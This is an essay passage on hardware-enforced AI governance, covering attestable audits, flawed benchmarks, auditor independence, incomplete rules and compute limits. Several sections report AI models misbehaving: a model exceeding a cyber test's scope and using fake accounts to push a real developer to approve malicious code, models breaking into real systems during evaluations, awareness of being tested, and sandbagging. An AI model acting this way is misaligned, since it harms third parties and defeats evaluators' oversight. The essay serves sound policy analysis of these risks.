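2. **Audit.** The auditor and the regulator agree on a test in advance. A fresh TEE attests to the software it is running. The developer and the auditor check this attestation, then upload the model and the test in encrypted form. The TEE runs the test and releases one overall score. It also signs a statement that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model and the test, and publishes the statement in a public log.
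3. **Use.** When the developer later loads a model to answer users, another TEE compares its fingerprint with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement naming the model's score.

The last stage is already a small hardware gate, since it blocks any model that hasn't been through the audit. But it has no minimum score, so a model that scores terribly can still run, and users decide how to interpret the result. A regulator who wanted an automatic release gate would have to add a minimum score.

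Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro service and tried it on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, which they compressed to fit into the protected memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests: MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions; a test of how well the model summarized text; and ToxicChat, which checked for toxic replies and was the only one of the three with much to do with harm.

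The protected version cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with 12 cents on an ordinary graphics processor, about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is lower because it compares an unprotected general-purpose processor with a graphics processor, which leaves out the cost of the protection. Speed is a bigger problem than cost. At 1.84 tokens a second, a million-token test would cost only $58 but take more than six days, while the graphics processor would finish in under an hour and a half. Schnabl and colleagues expect protected graphics processors to reduce the overhead to about five times, though any model too large for a single processor would still need the preparation stage.

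### What the signature leaves open

If nobody has broken the TEE or extracted its signing key, the signature proves that this model got this score on this test. The prototype's results show that a regulator would still have a lot to decide.

The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU in the TEE, and 52.6% and 48.6% on two unprotected machines. Schnabl and colleagues put such differences down to the randomness in how the model chooses its words. With a pass mark of 50%, the same model would have passed twice and failed once. A developer who could repeat the test might simply wait for a lucky run. If a model that ought to fail has a one-in-six chance of passing each time, ten attempts give it a chance of

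1 − (5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 84%.

The auditor has to upload the test for every run and so can count the attempts, but the gate needs a rule for how many attempts to allow and which result to use.

Testing a compressed copy can also understate what the full model can do. Llama scored 58.9% at full precision on the graphics processor, while the compressed copy scored 51.4%. If the questions had been about making weapons and the gate had blocked any model that scored above 55%, the copy would have passed, and the developer could then have released the full model, which was over the limit. The signed statement from the preparation stage proves where the copy came from, but not that the copy and the original are equally dangerous.

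Longer tests on full models would reduce these problems of precision. It is much harder to show that a test measures danger, or that a model will behave in use as it did in the test.

### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of programming ability, shows how a score can lose its meaning while people continue to report it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes the test as 500 problems drawn from 12 open-source projects, and now labels it "flawed". In each problem, the model has to fix a reported fault in a program, and automatic checks decide whether the fix works.

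The test had a role in safety as well as marketing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company developed such measures under its Preparedness Framework, its system for rating the risks of its models. The ability to complete software tasks unaided was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy, so a gate built in 2024 could plausibly have used this score.

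In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limits in the models. It audited 27.6% of the problems, concentrating on those that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole test, had checks that rejected working solutions. It also found that models had been trained on some of the problems and their solutions.

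Faulty checks lower test scores, and memorized answers raise them. Suppose a regulator blocked any model that scored above 85%, as too capable to release without further safeguards. A model that solved all 500 problems in its own way could lose 82 of them to faulty checks, score just under 84% and be released. A weaker model that had memorized the expected solutions might score above 85% and be blocked.

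OpenAI had tried to remove unfair problems when it created the test, and 18 months passed before it announced that so many remained. It now recommends another test, SWE-bench Pro. A company can make that switch with a blog post, but an automatic gate would keep applying the old score until whoever controls its rule agreed on a replacement.

Attestable audits would help keep models from scoring well on memorized answers, because the developer never sees the questions. But secrecy makes faulty checks harder to find. Outsiders could examine SWE-bench Verified because its problems were public. Under Schnabl and colleagues' design, auditors share the test only with regulators, who would need enough skilled programmers to look for faulty checks as OpenAI did, and would have to do so before the gate acted on a score.

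### Behaviour in the test and afterwards

A sound test can still give a misleading result if a model behaves differently when it is being watched. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs than before that the model was aware of being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

A dispute over Anthropic's models shows why this matters for a gate. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a test in which it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had switched on internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model exceeded the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*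 (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

Newer models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models recognized the test. A regulator might reasonably release the newer models if training explains the improvement, and should hold them back and look for a better test if awareness explains it, but the gate receives the same low incident count in both cases.

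The count also depends on how many times the tester repeats the test. If a model misbehaves in 9 of every 43 runs and the runs are independent, a set of five runs will show no misbehavior about 31% of the time.

Sometimes the conditions of the test aren't what the tester believes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during evaluations. An outside partner had built the evaluations, which told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a configuration error, it was connected to the open internet. A signature on the test code would have been valid in all four cases and would not have revealed the error, which lay in the surrounding network. (The prototype's tests avoid this because they consist of questions and answers, but a test of hacking ability has to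 give the model something to hack.)

Anthropic found three of the four cases by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth only in August, in a set of records the search had missed, while gathering material to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. An automatic gate supplied with the first count would have treated three as the final number.

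### A reviewer with access to withheld evidence

METR's reviews show the kind of judgement that a gate would have to turn into a pass or a fail. In October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's case that, as of July, Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

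A simple pass would omit that reasoning. Limited ability is a good reason to release one model, but it no longer applies once the company builds a more capable one.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" because they had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could have followed the same reasoning and been more reassured. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say their conclusions didn't change.

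METR got much deeper access for its next assessment, but more of the evidence stayed private. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

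METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models had been low, but called it "plausible" that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A gate with the rule "release if the risk is low" would open. If the rule were "stop if the model has crossed the warning threshold", someone would first have to turn "plausible" into yes or no, and that person would in effect be making the decision.

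Even if hardware signed METR's verdict, the public would still be relying on METR's reading of documents the public can't see. That makes the reviewer's independence more important, and this independence depends partly on who pays for the review.

### Who pays the auditor?

The best evidence on this comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The plants chose the auditors and paid them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. About half carried on as before. For the others, the experiment changed several things:

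- The regulator assigned auditors to plants at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool.
- Independent engineers went back to some plants and repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, when 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

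An automatic gate would have done little good under the old system. A machine that shut every plant whose report showed too many particles would have closed 7% of plants and left most of the offenders running. The reported readings clustered just below the limit, and AI safety test results would probably cluster near the pass mark in the same way if the company being tested chose the tester.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the common pool, random assignment, repeat measurements and accuracy bonuses together, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement, or that a common pool is enough by itself. The repeat measurements may have mattered a great deal, because they gave auditors reason to expect that someone would catch a false reading.

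### The auditors that six AI companies will hire

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI). The accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

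*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The published commitments don't specify how the companies will choose their auditors or who will pay them. The word "hire" suggests that each company will choose and pay its own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did.

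Anthropic has disclosed more than the commitments require. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic has given six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, but can still require some redactions. It also pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged, when it announced this, that pooled or government funding would be better.

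| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | Six AI companies, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | Apparently the company; no procedure published |
| Who pays | The plant | Common pool, fixed fee | Not stated; Anthropic pays Accenture |
| Who checks the auditor | No routine repeat measurements | Independent engineers, on a random sample | Nothing published |
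| Who receives the report | State regulator | State regulator | Board committee |

Six companies could afford a common pool to pay auditors. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because few organizations can evaluate a frontier model, and a company may object to showing its secrets to an auditor it didn't choose. Repeat measurement is harder still. An engineer can take a second reading from a chimney, and a second laboratory can rerun a test and compare scores, but nobody can check a judgement such as "the risk is low" in the same way. The absence of a catastrophe wouldn't prove the auditor right, because the company may have been lucky.

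A signed record of the score and exactly which model was given which test would let a second auditor, chosen and paid by someone else, repeat the test and expose a false result. The hardware would then serve much the same purpose as Gujarat's engineers, whether or not it also controlled a gate.

### Automatic release or a human decision

The argument for automatic release is that people are open to pressure. A company's managers want to launch, and an official may have political reasons to let them. METR could publish its doubts about Anthropic's reports, but its reviews did not oblige the company to hold a model back. An automatic gate would at least make release depend on a passing score.

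An automatic gate's wrongful blocks are more likely to be discovered than its wrongful releases. Suppose companies submit 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous. A fairly good test catches 4 of the 5 and wrongly fails 10 of the 95 safe ones. The gate then blocks 14 models and releases 86, one of them dangerous. Companies whose models were blocked will complain, and a review of their complaints can clear the 10 safe ones. No company will complain that its model passed, so an appeals process will probably never examine the dangerous model that was released.

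Wrongly blocking a model is also easier to undo than wrongly releasing one. The company can retest a blocked model after a short delay, but nobody can recall the copies of a released one.

Both points favour letting a failed test block a release automatically, but requiring a person to approve a release after a pass. That person could ask how many times the company ran the test, whether the model seemed to recognize it, and what the auditor saw but couldn't publish. The company couldn't use its influence over the official to get around a failed test, though it could still try to influence the approval. In the example, someone would have to review 86 models carefully to find the dangerous one. That is a lot of work for a regulator, but the actual number would be much smaller because only a few companies train frontier models.

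The arrangement works less well if reviewers start treating a pass as sufficient and approve everything with a valid signature. That habit would be easier to notice if reviewers were required to publish their reasons and a list of the evidence they had to withhold, as METR did in November.

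## Does the written rule say what its authors meant, and who may overrule it?

An enforcer can do something nobody wanted even when all the reports it receives are accurate and come from honest sources. This happens when the people who wrote its rule didn't foresee a case, or wrote something other than what they meant. A bet on a chess tournament is a small example.

### One payout and two champions

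On 31 December 2024, Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi played the final of the World Blitz Championship in New York. Carlsen won the first two games of a four-game match, and Nepomniachtchi won the next two. After three drawn sudden-death games, Carlsen suggested sharing the title. According to *World Blitz Championship*, a report by the International Chess Federation (FIDE), the request went to the federation's president, Arkady Dvorkovich, who accepted it. No two players had shared an individual world chess title before.

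Polymarket had a bet on the tournament, with shares in several named players and a share for "another person". Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025) point out in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* that the contract could mark only one outcome as true. (They mistakenly add that the two men won different sections, when both won the Open title.) Rahman and colleagues explain that such a contract may not hold enough money to pay everyone if two outcomes are true.

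Struct's *Will another person win the 2024 World Blitz Championship* gives the rule for the bet's catch-all share. The rule covered a cancelled tournament and one still unfinished at the end of March 2025, but not a shared title. About $6 million changed hands in that share, and its last listed trades were at 99.9 cents, so traders evidently expected it to pay. Nobody disputed what had happened in New York, but the rule left open whether a player who shares first place "wins this tournament". A better source of chess results could not have answered that question.

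A tie rule would have been easy to write. A later bet, shown in Struct's *Will Fabiano Caruana win the 2025 Grand Chess Tour Finals*, has one that pays whoever's surname comes first alphabetically. That rule would have arbitrarily favoured Carlsen over Nepomniachtchi, but traders would have known about it before they bet. The rule for the next World Blitz Championship, in Struct's *Will Nihal Sarin win the 2025 FIDE World Blitz Open Championship*, covers a tournament with no winner but still not one with two. Polymarket's traders had already fought over a similar gap in 2022, when Time magazine named both Volodymyr Zelensky and "the spirit of Ukraine" as its Person of the Year.

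### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. In 2016 it raised 12.7 million ether, then worth about $150 million. Its investors were supposed to vote on which projects to finance, and those who strongly disagreed with a decision could move their share into a separate "child" fund.

In June 2016 somebody used a mistake in the contract's code to take far more than their share. The contract paid out before it updated the investor's balance, so it could pay the same balance repeatedly. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) puts the loss at roughly $60 million, and Cryptonewz (2020) at $55 million, or 3.6 million ether. The contract did what its code specified, and it needed no facts from outside the blockchain, so the loss did not come from a false oracle report.

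The stolen ether was in a child fund, and the attacker couldn't take it out for at least 27 days. On 17 June the Ethereum Foundation's *Critical Update Re* (2016) proposed using that time to distribute software that would reject any attempt to withdraw it. Eleven days later, according to Gerard's *The DAO*, three researchers warned that this software could itself expose the network to attack. On 20 July the community adopted a more drastic change, known as a hard fork. The new version of the ledger moved the ether to a contract from which The DAO's investors could reclaim it.

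Ethereum's resistance to tampering had not failed in the ordinary sense, since no single party can alter the ledger. But the ledger is whichever version the people running the network's computers agree to use, and enough of them agreed to use a different one.

### Was the code the agreement?

The case for leaving the ledger alone began with The DAO's own terms. Fortune (2016) quoted its website, which stated that no description could add obligations "beyond those set forth in the DAO's code". An open letter, supposedly from the attacker, relied on the same terms. In the copy posted by nettime's substance investor (2016), the writer calls a fork a "seizure of my legitimate and rightful ether" and claims to have taken the ether lawfully under the contract. Gerard thinks the letter was probably trolling, but the argument doesn't depend on who wrote it, because investors had agreed that the code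 would control if it conflicted with the description.

Opponents of the fork also objected because some of its influential supporters had put money into The DAO and stood to get it back, as Fortune (2016) reported. If a group with enough influence could reverse a transaction it disliked, other users had less reason to rely on the ledger. Some opponents kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker still had the money. By September 2016, its coins were worth $119 million in total.

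On the other side, Emin Gün Sirer, a computer scientist at Cornell, later asked, "Is code law or do these systems serve human purposes?" Investors had joined a fund to finance projects, and hardly any of them would have knowingly agreed to let one member empty it. The code itself supports this view. It recorded each investor's balance, and that record has little purpose if, as the attacker's reading implies, it doesn't limit what the investor can withdraw.

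I find no way to honour both positions in full, but they answer different questions.

The terms are strong evidence of what investors had agreed to, and the balance record of what the programmers meant, but neither establishes who was entitled to choose between them. In practice, the people running Ethereum's computers chose. They had a further reason to act because the attacker held about 4% of all ether, which was worth only about $1.5 billion in total. If the theft had been only $60,000 through the same mistake, the thief would probably have kept the money.

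### Hyperliquid, March 2025

Hyperliquid, a blockchain exchange for bets on cryptocurrency prices, overruled one of its own markets much faster. On 26 March 2025, a pool of users' money that takes over failing positions ended up with a large bet against JELLY, a small cryptocurrency. JELLY's price then rose steeply, giving the pool a paper loss of more than $10 million. The exchange's validators, who run the computers that maintain its ledger, voted that day to close the market. They settled the bets at $0.0095, although JELLY was trading at around $0.05.

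The pool made a profit of about $700,000 at the validators' price. Traders who had bet on a rise received much less than they would have at the market price, and Hyperliquid promised to compensate them unless it had flagged their accounts as suspicious.

The validators had good reason to distrust a price that had jumped so far in a thin market, but that didn't make $0.0095 the right one. They could have used an average from before the jump, or cancelled the bets and returned everyone's stake. The price they chose also turned the pool's loss into a gain. Ethereum's users argued in public for 33 days before they changed the ledger, whereas Hyperliquid's traders learned of the new price after it was final. A slower process might have allowed a fairer price, but the pool could have lost millions more in the meantime.

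### Why no rule covers everything

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every possible case. All contracts of any complexity are incomplete, partly because the number of cases grows so quickly. If an agreement depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, there are 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million. Drafters therefore write rules for the cases they consider likely or important. If a case has probability p and would cost L if the contract didn't cover it, a clause that costs k to negotiate is worth adding when

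p × L > k.

For a shared world title, p must have seemed close to zero, since no title had ever been shared. Most contracts also end without trouble, so drafters have little reason to look harder for such cases. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes on Polymarket against 159,447 proposed answers, or about 1%, and many disputes have nothing to do with wording. The inequality can't be applied to a case nobody has thought of, because nobody can estimate its p.

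Someone must therefore have the right to decide what the contract leaves open. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart called this a residual right of control, and argued in the 1980s that it matters a great deal who holds it. Prediction markets support their argument. In February 2026, traders on Polymarket and Kalshi argued over whether Cardi B's dancing onstage at the Super Bowl was a "performance". Polymarket decided that it was, while Kalshi in effect gave refunds, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026). The law firm Steptoe warns in *It's Not on the House* that traders who lose under such decisions may take their complaints to regulators or the courts.

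A right to decide unforeseen cases can also become a power to overrule almost any regulation, if the person who holds it decides which cases are unforeseen. Chess.com's *Carlsen, Nepomniachtchi Agree To Share World Blitz Title, Ju Wins Women's* quotes the two regulations that applied in New York. One required the finalists to keep playing sudden-death games until somebody won. The other referred any "unforeseen situation not covered in these Regulations" to the president. A drawn game was plainly covered, and the remedy was another game. President Dvorkovich's defenders could answer that no regulation dealt with two tired finalists who both asked to stop. The grandmasters Hikaru Nakamura and Hans Niemann rejected the decision to share the title, and 56% of voters in Nakamura's online poll agreed with them.

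### Room for judgement

Contracts in ordinary language often deliberately leave room for judgement. A supplier might promise to deliver within a "reasonable" time, and if a flood closes the road, a judge can take that into account. A program needs a number, such as 14 days, and will charge the penalty on the fifteenth day even if there was a flood. The programmer can add an exception for floods, but then has to define a flood and find an oracle to report one. A common argument against replacing legal contracts with code is that vague words, which can look like poor drafting, may be what makes a contract workable when something unexpected happens.

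Polymarket's rules are an awkward compromise between the two. Rahman and colleagues found that the rule writers copy phrases such as "a consensus of credible reporting" from one bet to the next, and that the rules for a bet on whether Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin would hug included a paragraph defining a hug. Polymarket can also publish "additional context" while a bet is open. These notes fill gaps, but they can change the bet after people have bought shares, and some traders may not see them. Token holders can also overrule the notes, as they did in the Ukraine minerals market when they voted against Polymarket's clarification.

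Advocates of legal language tend to understate the drawbacks of judgement. A judge may be slow, biased or hard to predict, and the traders on two platforms who watched the same dance could reasonably have preferred a crude definition they could read in advance. Precise rules work well where cases are alike and mistakes are easy to correct, but badly where the thing being regulated keeps changing.

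### A limit that drifts

Limits on training AI models have this problem. They are meant to address what a model can do, and they use the number of operations, which a chip can count, as a proxy. The relation between the two changes every year.

In December 2026, Anthropic stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it had used under 10²⁶ operations each to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some at the frontier. If every AI chip had carried a gate that correctly counted operations and enforced a limit of 10²⁶ per model, all of those models would still have been allowed through.

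Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers can reach the same level of ability with about a sixth of the computing. Let L be a fixed limit and g the yearly gain. After t years, a model trained right up to the limit is as capable as one that would originally have needed

L × gᵗ

operations. With g = 6, a limit of 10²⁶ allows the equivalent of 6 × 10²⁶ after one year and 3.6 × 10²⁷ after two. To keep the same level of ability out of reach, regulators would have to cut the limit to about 2.8 × 10²⁴ within two years, or by about 36% every three months.

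The sixfold figure is an estimate. If the true gain is threefold a year, the limit loosens by a factor of 9 in two years instead of 36. Gains may also differ between kinds of ability, so no single number would keep a limit in step with both hacking and biology. A cap on computing would still restrain developers who wanted to combine better algorithms with more chips.

Lowering the limit makes it harder to enforce. The hundred hidden chips that would need decades to reach 10²⁶ operations could reach 2.8 × 10²⁴ in less than 11 months at full speed. A lower limit would also apply to more companies and universities whose models are harmless.

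A law can let people contest or override a crude numerical threshold, but a threshold enforced by a hardware gate would be final. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose the risks that usually come with such capabilities, and the European Commission can amend the threshold or designate a model that falls below it.

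Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could instead test a model's abilities regularly during training and stop if the model became too capable. That would be closer to the rule's purpose. However, they say that ensuring developers haven't trained a model to do badly on the tests is a very difficult open problem.

### Who may change the number?

When nobody can change a rule, its limit drifts away from what was intended, and a mistake like The DAO's stays in place permanently. But giving someone the power to change the rule gives anyone who wants a different one a reason to bribe, threaten or rob that person. Strangers threatened a journalist over a missile report because of the money at stake, and a forbidden training run could be worth far more.

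Petrie and colleagues designed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees so that the rules could change without a new treaty for each problem. They propose that a new rule require signatures from either certain key states or a large majority of all participating states. Every device would have to install an update periodically, perhaps every three months, and the approving states could shorten or lengthen that interval.

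Requiring more signatures makes a harmful rule less likely to pass but a useful one easier to obstruct. Suppose there are five approvers. Each has a 10% chance of signing a harmful rule, whether because of theft, pressure or poor judgement, and a 10% chance of refusing a good one. If they act independently, the results are:

| Signatures required | Chance that a harmful rule passes | Chance that a good update fails |
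|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Sharing the power helps against a single thief or corrupt official. But states don't act independently. Allies may sign together, which makes a harmful rule more likely to pass than the table shows. A rival may also refuse a good update to gain something in another negotiation.

The approvers also have a stake in the result. The fork's influential supporters had money in The DAO, and Hyperliquid's validators rescued their own exchange's pool. Under the flexible-guarantee proposal, the states that approve the rules are home to the companies the rules restrain.

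### Deadlock, emergencies and outsiders

If the approvers can't agree on an update, Aarne and Petrie would let some of them extend the old version, so that no single state could stop every chip by refusing to sign. But a fixed limit becomes looser in practice as training becomes more efficient. With efficiency growing sixfold a year, each three-month extension lets developers train models that would previously have needed about 1.6 times as much computing. A state that wants a looser rule can therefore get one without proposing it, by agreeing to every extension and refusing every cut.

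One remedy would be to write the cuts into the original rule, so that the limit falls by 36% every three months unless the approvers agree otherwise. Delay would then favour the states that want a strict limit. But the schedule would also build a guess about future research into the enforcer. If the true gain were threefold a year, the limit would be four times too strict after two years, and a state that preferred the stricter limit could block the correction.

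Emergencies are harder to handle. If a developer finds a mistake in the approved code that resets the operation count, some devices may not need to install a correction for another three months, even if all the approvers sign it within a day. In 90 days, 100,000 chips that perform 10¹⁵ operations a second could do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations at a normal 40% efficiency, three times the limit. The approvers could set a shorter interval in advance, but honest operators would have to install updates more often and could be locked out more often.

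Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that every side can inspect it, which should catch many mistakes but not all of them. The DAO's code was public, and Gerard's notes cite a call for a moratorium on the fund, made three weeks before the theft. They also cite a post titled "No DAO funds at risk" by Stephen Tual, whose company had developed the code. Tual published it on 12 June, five days before the Ethereum Foundation's emergency notice.

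The delay before the attacker could withdraw saved The DAO's investors. A similar delay might work for AI models. Since flexible-guarantee devices could encrypt a model before it leaves the enclosure, the rule could keep every large model locked in for a month after training. If someone discovered during that month that the model had broken the limit, the approvers could refuse to release it.

Sharing power among several states also does little to protect people outside the group. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling computing would have "significant potential for abuse", and argue that requiring several major states to approve each rule would keep any one of them from using the system for its own political ends. That requirement protects the major states from one another, but they could still easily pass a rule that suited all of them, such as a limit that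 kept smaller countries from training competitive models. Petrie and colleagues also list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among their possible baseline rules. Later updates could not restrict these uses of the chips, and the approvers would have to choose them before knowing which ones were dangerous.

Unlike Ethereum's dissenters, who could keep using the old ledger, the owner of a gated chip can't keep the old rule, because the device locks when its firmware expires. Petrie and colleagues note that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing chips without the mechanism. Few states can make their own chips, and those that can are likely to be among the approvers already.

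## Does securing one point merely move the cheating, and what reduces it?

A company that can't alter the rule in its AI chips might still forge a test result, pressure an inspector, or train its model on chips outside the scheme. Criminologists use the term "displacement" for this kind of shift, in which securing one point moves the cheating to another.

In its strong form, the displacement claim is that all the cheating moves, mostly to the enforcer's inputs, so a tamper-proof enforcer changes the method and nothing else. In its weak form, some of the cheating moves, at a higher cost to the cheater, and the rest stops. If an enforcer blocks V violations and a fraction d of them reappear elsewhere, the net reduction is

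V × (1 − d).

The strong claim is that d = 1. Hardware gates for AI are still mostly designs, so nobody can measure d for them yet, but researchers and regulators have looked for displacement in other areas after security was tightened.

### What happens to blocked crimes

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that tried to prevent crime by changing the situations in which it happens. It concluded that displacement, in which crime shifts to other places or categories, is the exception. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, the evaluations contained 572 tests for displacement, and 26% of them found some. In 27%, crime also fell in places or categories that the project hadn't targeted, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

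These are percentages of tests, not of crimes, so a project that pushed 5% of its burglaries into the next street would count the same as one that pushed 80% there. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison of sizes, less crime moved to nearby areas, on average, than the project prevented. For ordinary crime, then, d is usually well below 1.

After security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles was tightened in the early 1990s, crimes at the machines fell, and there was no sign that offenders moved to bank robbery. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, suggest that the benefits sometimes spread because offenders don't know how far the extra risk extends and overestimate how much less rewarding the crime has become.

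The 26% is a weak guide to how AI companies would behave. Nearly half the tests looked for crime moving to another place. Forging an input is closest to a change of tactics, which only 49 tests looked for and 11 found. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also reports that career criminals and people who steal for money are more likely to switch than opportunists are, especially if they already know another method. A casual shoplifter won't travel to a distant supermarket just because the local one has installed better security. A company with billions of dollars at stake has much more reason to look for another way to cheat, and its skilled engineers and thorough knowledge of its own data centres would help it find one.

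The figures may also be too low, because offenders sometimes switch to crimes that are hard to detect, such as skilled forgery.

### Breath tests and borrowed breath

Many American cars already contain a hardware gate called an alcohol ignition interlock. It is a breath tester wired to the ignition, and the car won't start if the sample contains too much alcohol. Courts and licensing departments require interlocks for people convicted of drunk driving. *State of the Practice of State Alcohol Ignition Interlock Programs* (Barrett, Robertson and Vanlaar, 2023) estimates that about 676,000 were in American vehicles at some point in 2018.

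Ignition interlocks reduce repeat drink driving while they are in the car. The Community Guide's *Motor Vehicle Injury Alcohol-Impaired Driving* reports that re-arrests fell by a median of 67% across 13 studies. Most of these studies compared drivers who had interlocks with drivers whose licences were suspended, so the groups may have differed from the start. Cochrane's *Alcohol ignition interlocks may stop repeat drink driving offences* also reports that most of the research was not of high quality. In one trial that assigned drivers at random, 17 of 698 drivers in the interlock group reoffended, compared with 46 of 689 in the control group, a reduction of 64%, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Alcohol Ignition Interlocks*.

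This is fairly direct evidence against the strong claim. Police can arrest a drunk driver in any car, so re-arrests would have stayed about the same if everyone the device stopped had borrowed another car. *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) cites research suggesting that access to a car without an interlock did not greatly weaken the effect.

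Most of the effect disappears once the interlock is removed. In nine of the studies that Elder and colleagues reviewed, drivers who had used interlocks were re-arrested after removal at a median of 93% of the comparison group's rate. However, Barrett and colleagues cite a 2010 study of New Mexico's programme that found 39% fewer repeat offences after removal, although earlier studies of the same programme found that the benefit faded. Overall, the interlock seems to restrain drivers without changing their habits much, so the programme has to keep restraining them or also treat their drinking.

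A bigger weakness is that most offenders never get an interlock. Participation in the reviewed programmes ranged from under 1% to 64%, with a median of 13%. Many offenders preferred a suspended licence, and some of those went on driving illegally. Others avoided the device by saying they had no car. If a share s of offenders take part and the device cuts their repeat offences by a fraction e, total repeat offences fall by

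s × e.

With s = 0.13 and e = 0.67, the total reduction is about 9%, assuming that participants would otherwise have reoffended as often as other offenders. Improving the breath tester until e reached 1 would raise this only to 13%. Changing the alternative to the interlock has a larger effect. When one programme made the alternative electronically monitored home arrest, about two thirds of offenders chose the interlock, which would bring the total reduction to about 45%.

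Associated Press (2012) reported that some drivers in Washington State who did have interlocks had asked friends, relatives or children to blow into the device. The breath tester measured these samples correctly, but they came from the wrong person. From the start of 2013 the state required interlocks to take a photograph at every use. By the time of Barrett and colleagues' report, 33 states required cameras. The photographs also stop a driver who fails a test from blaming somebody else.

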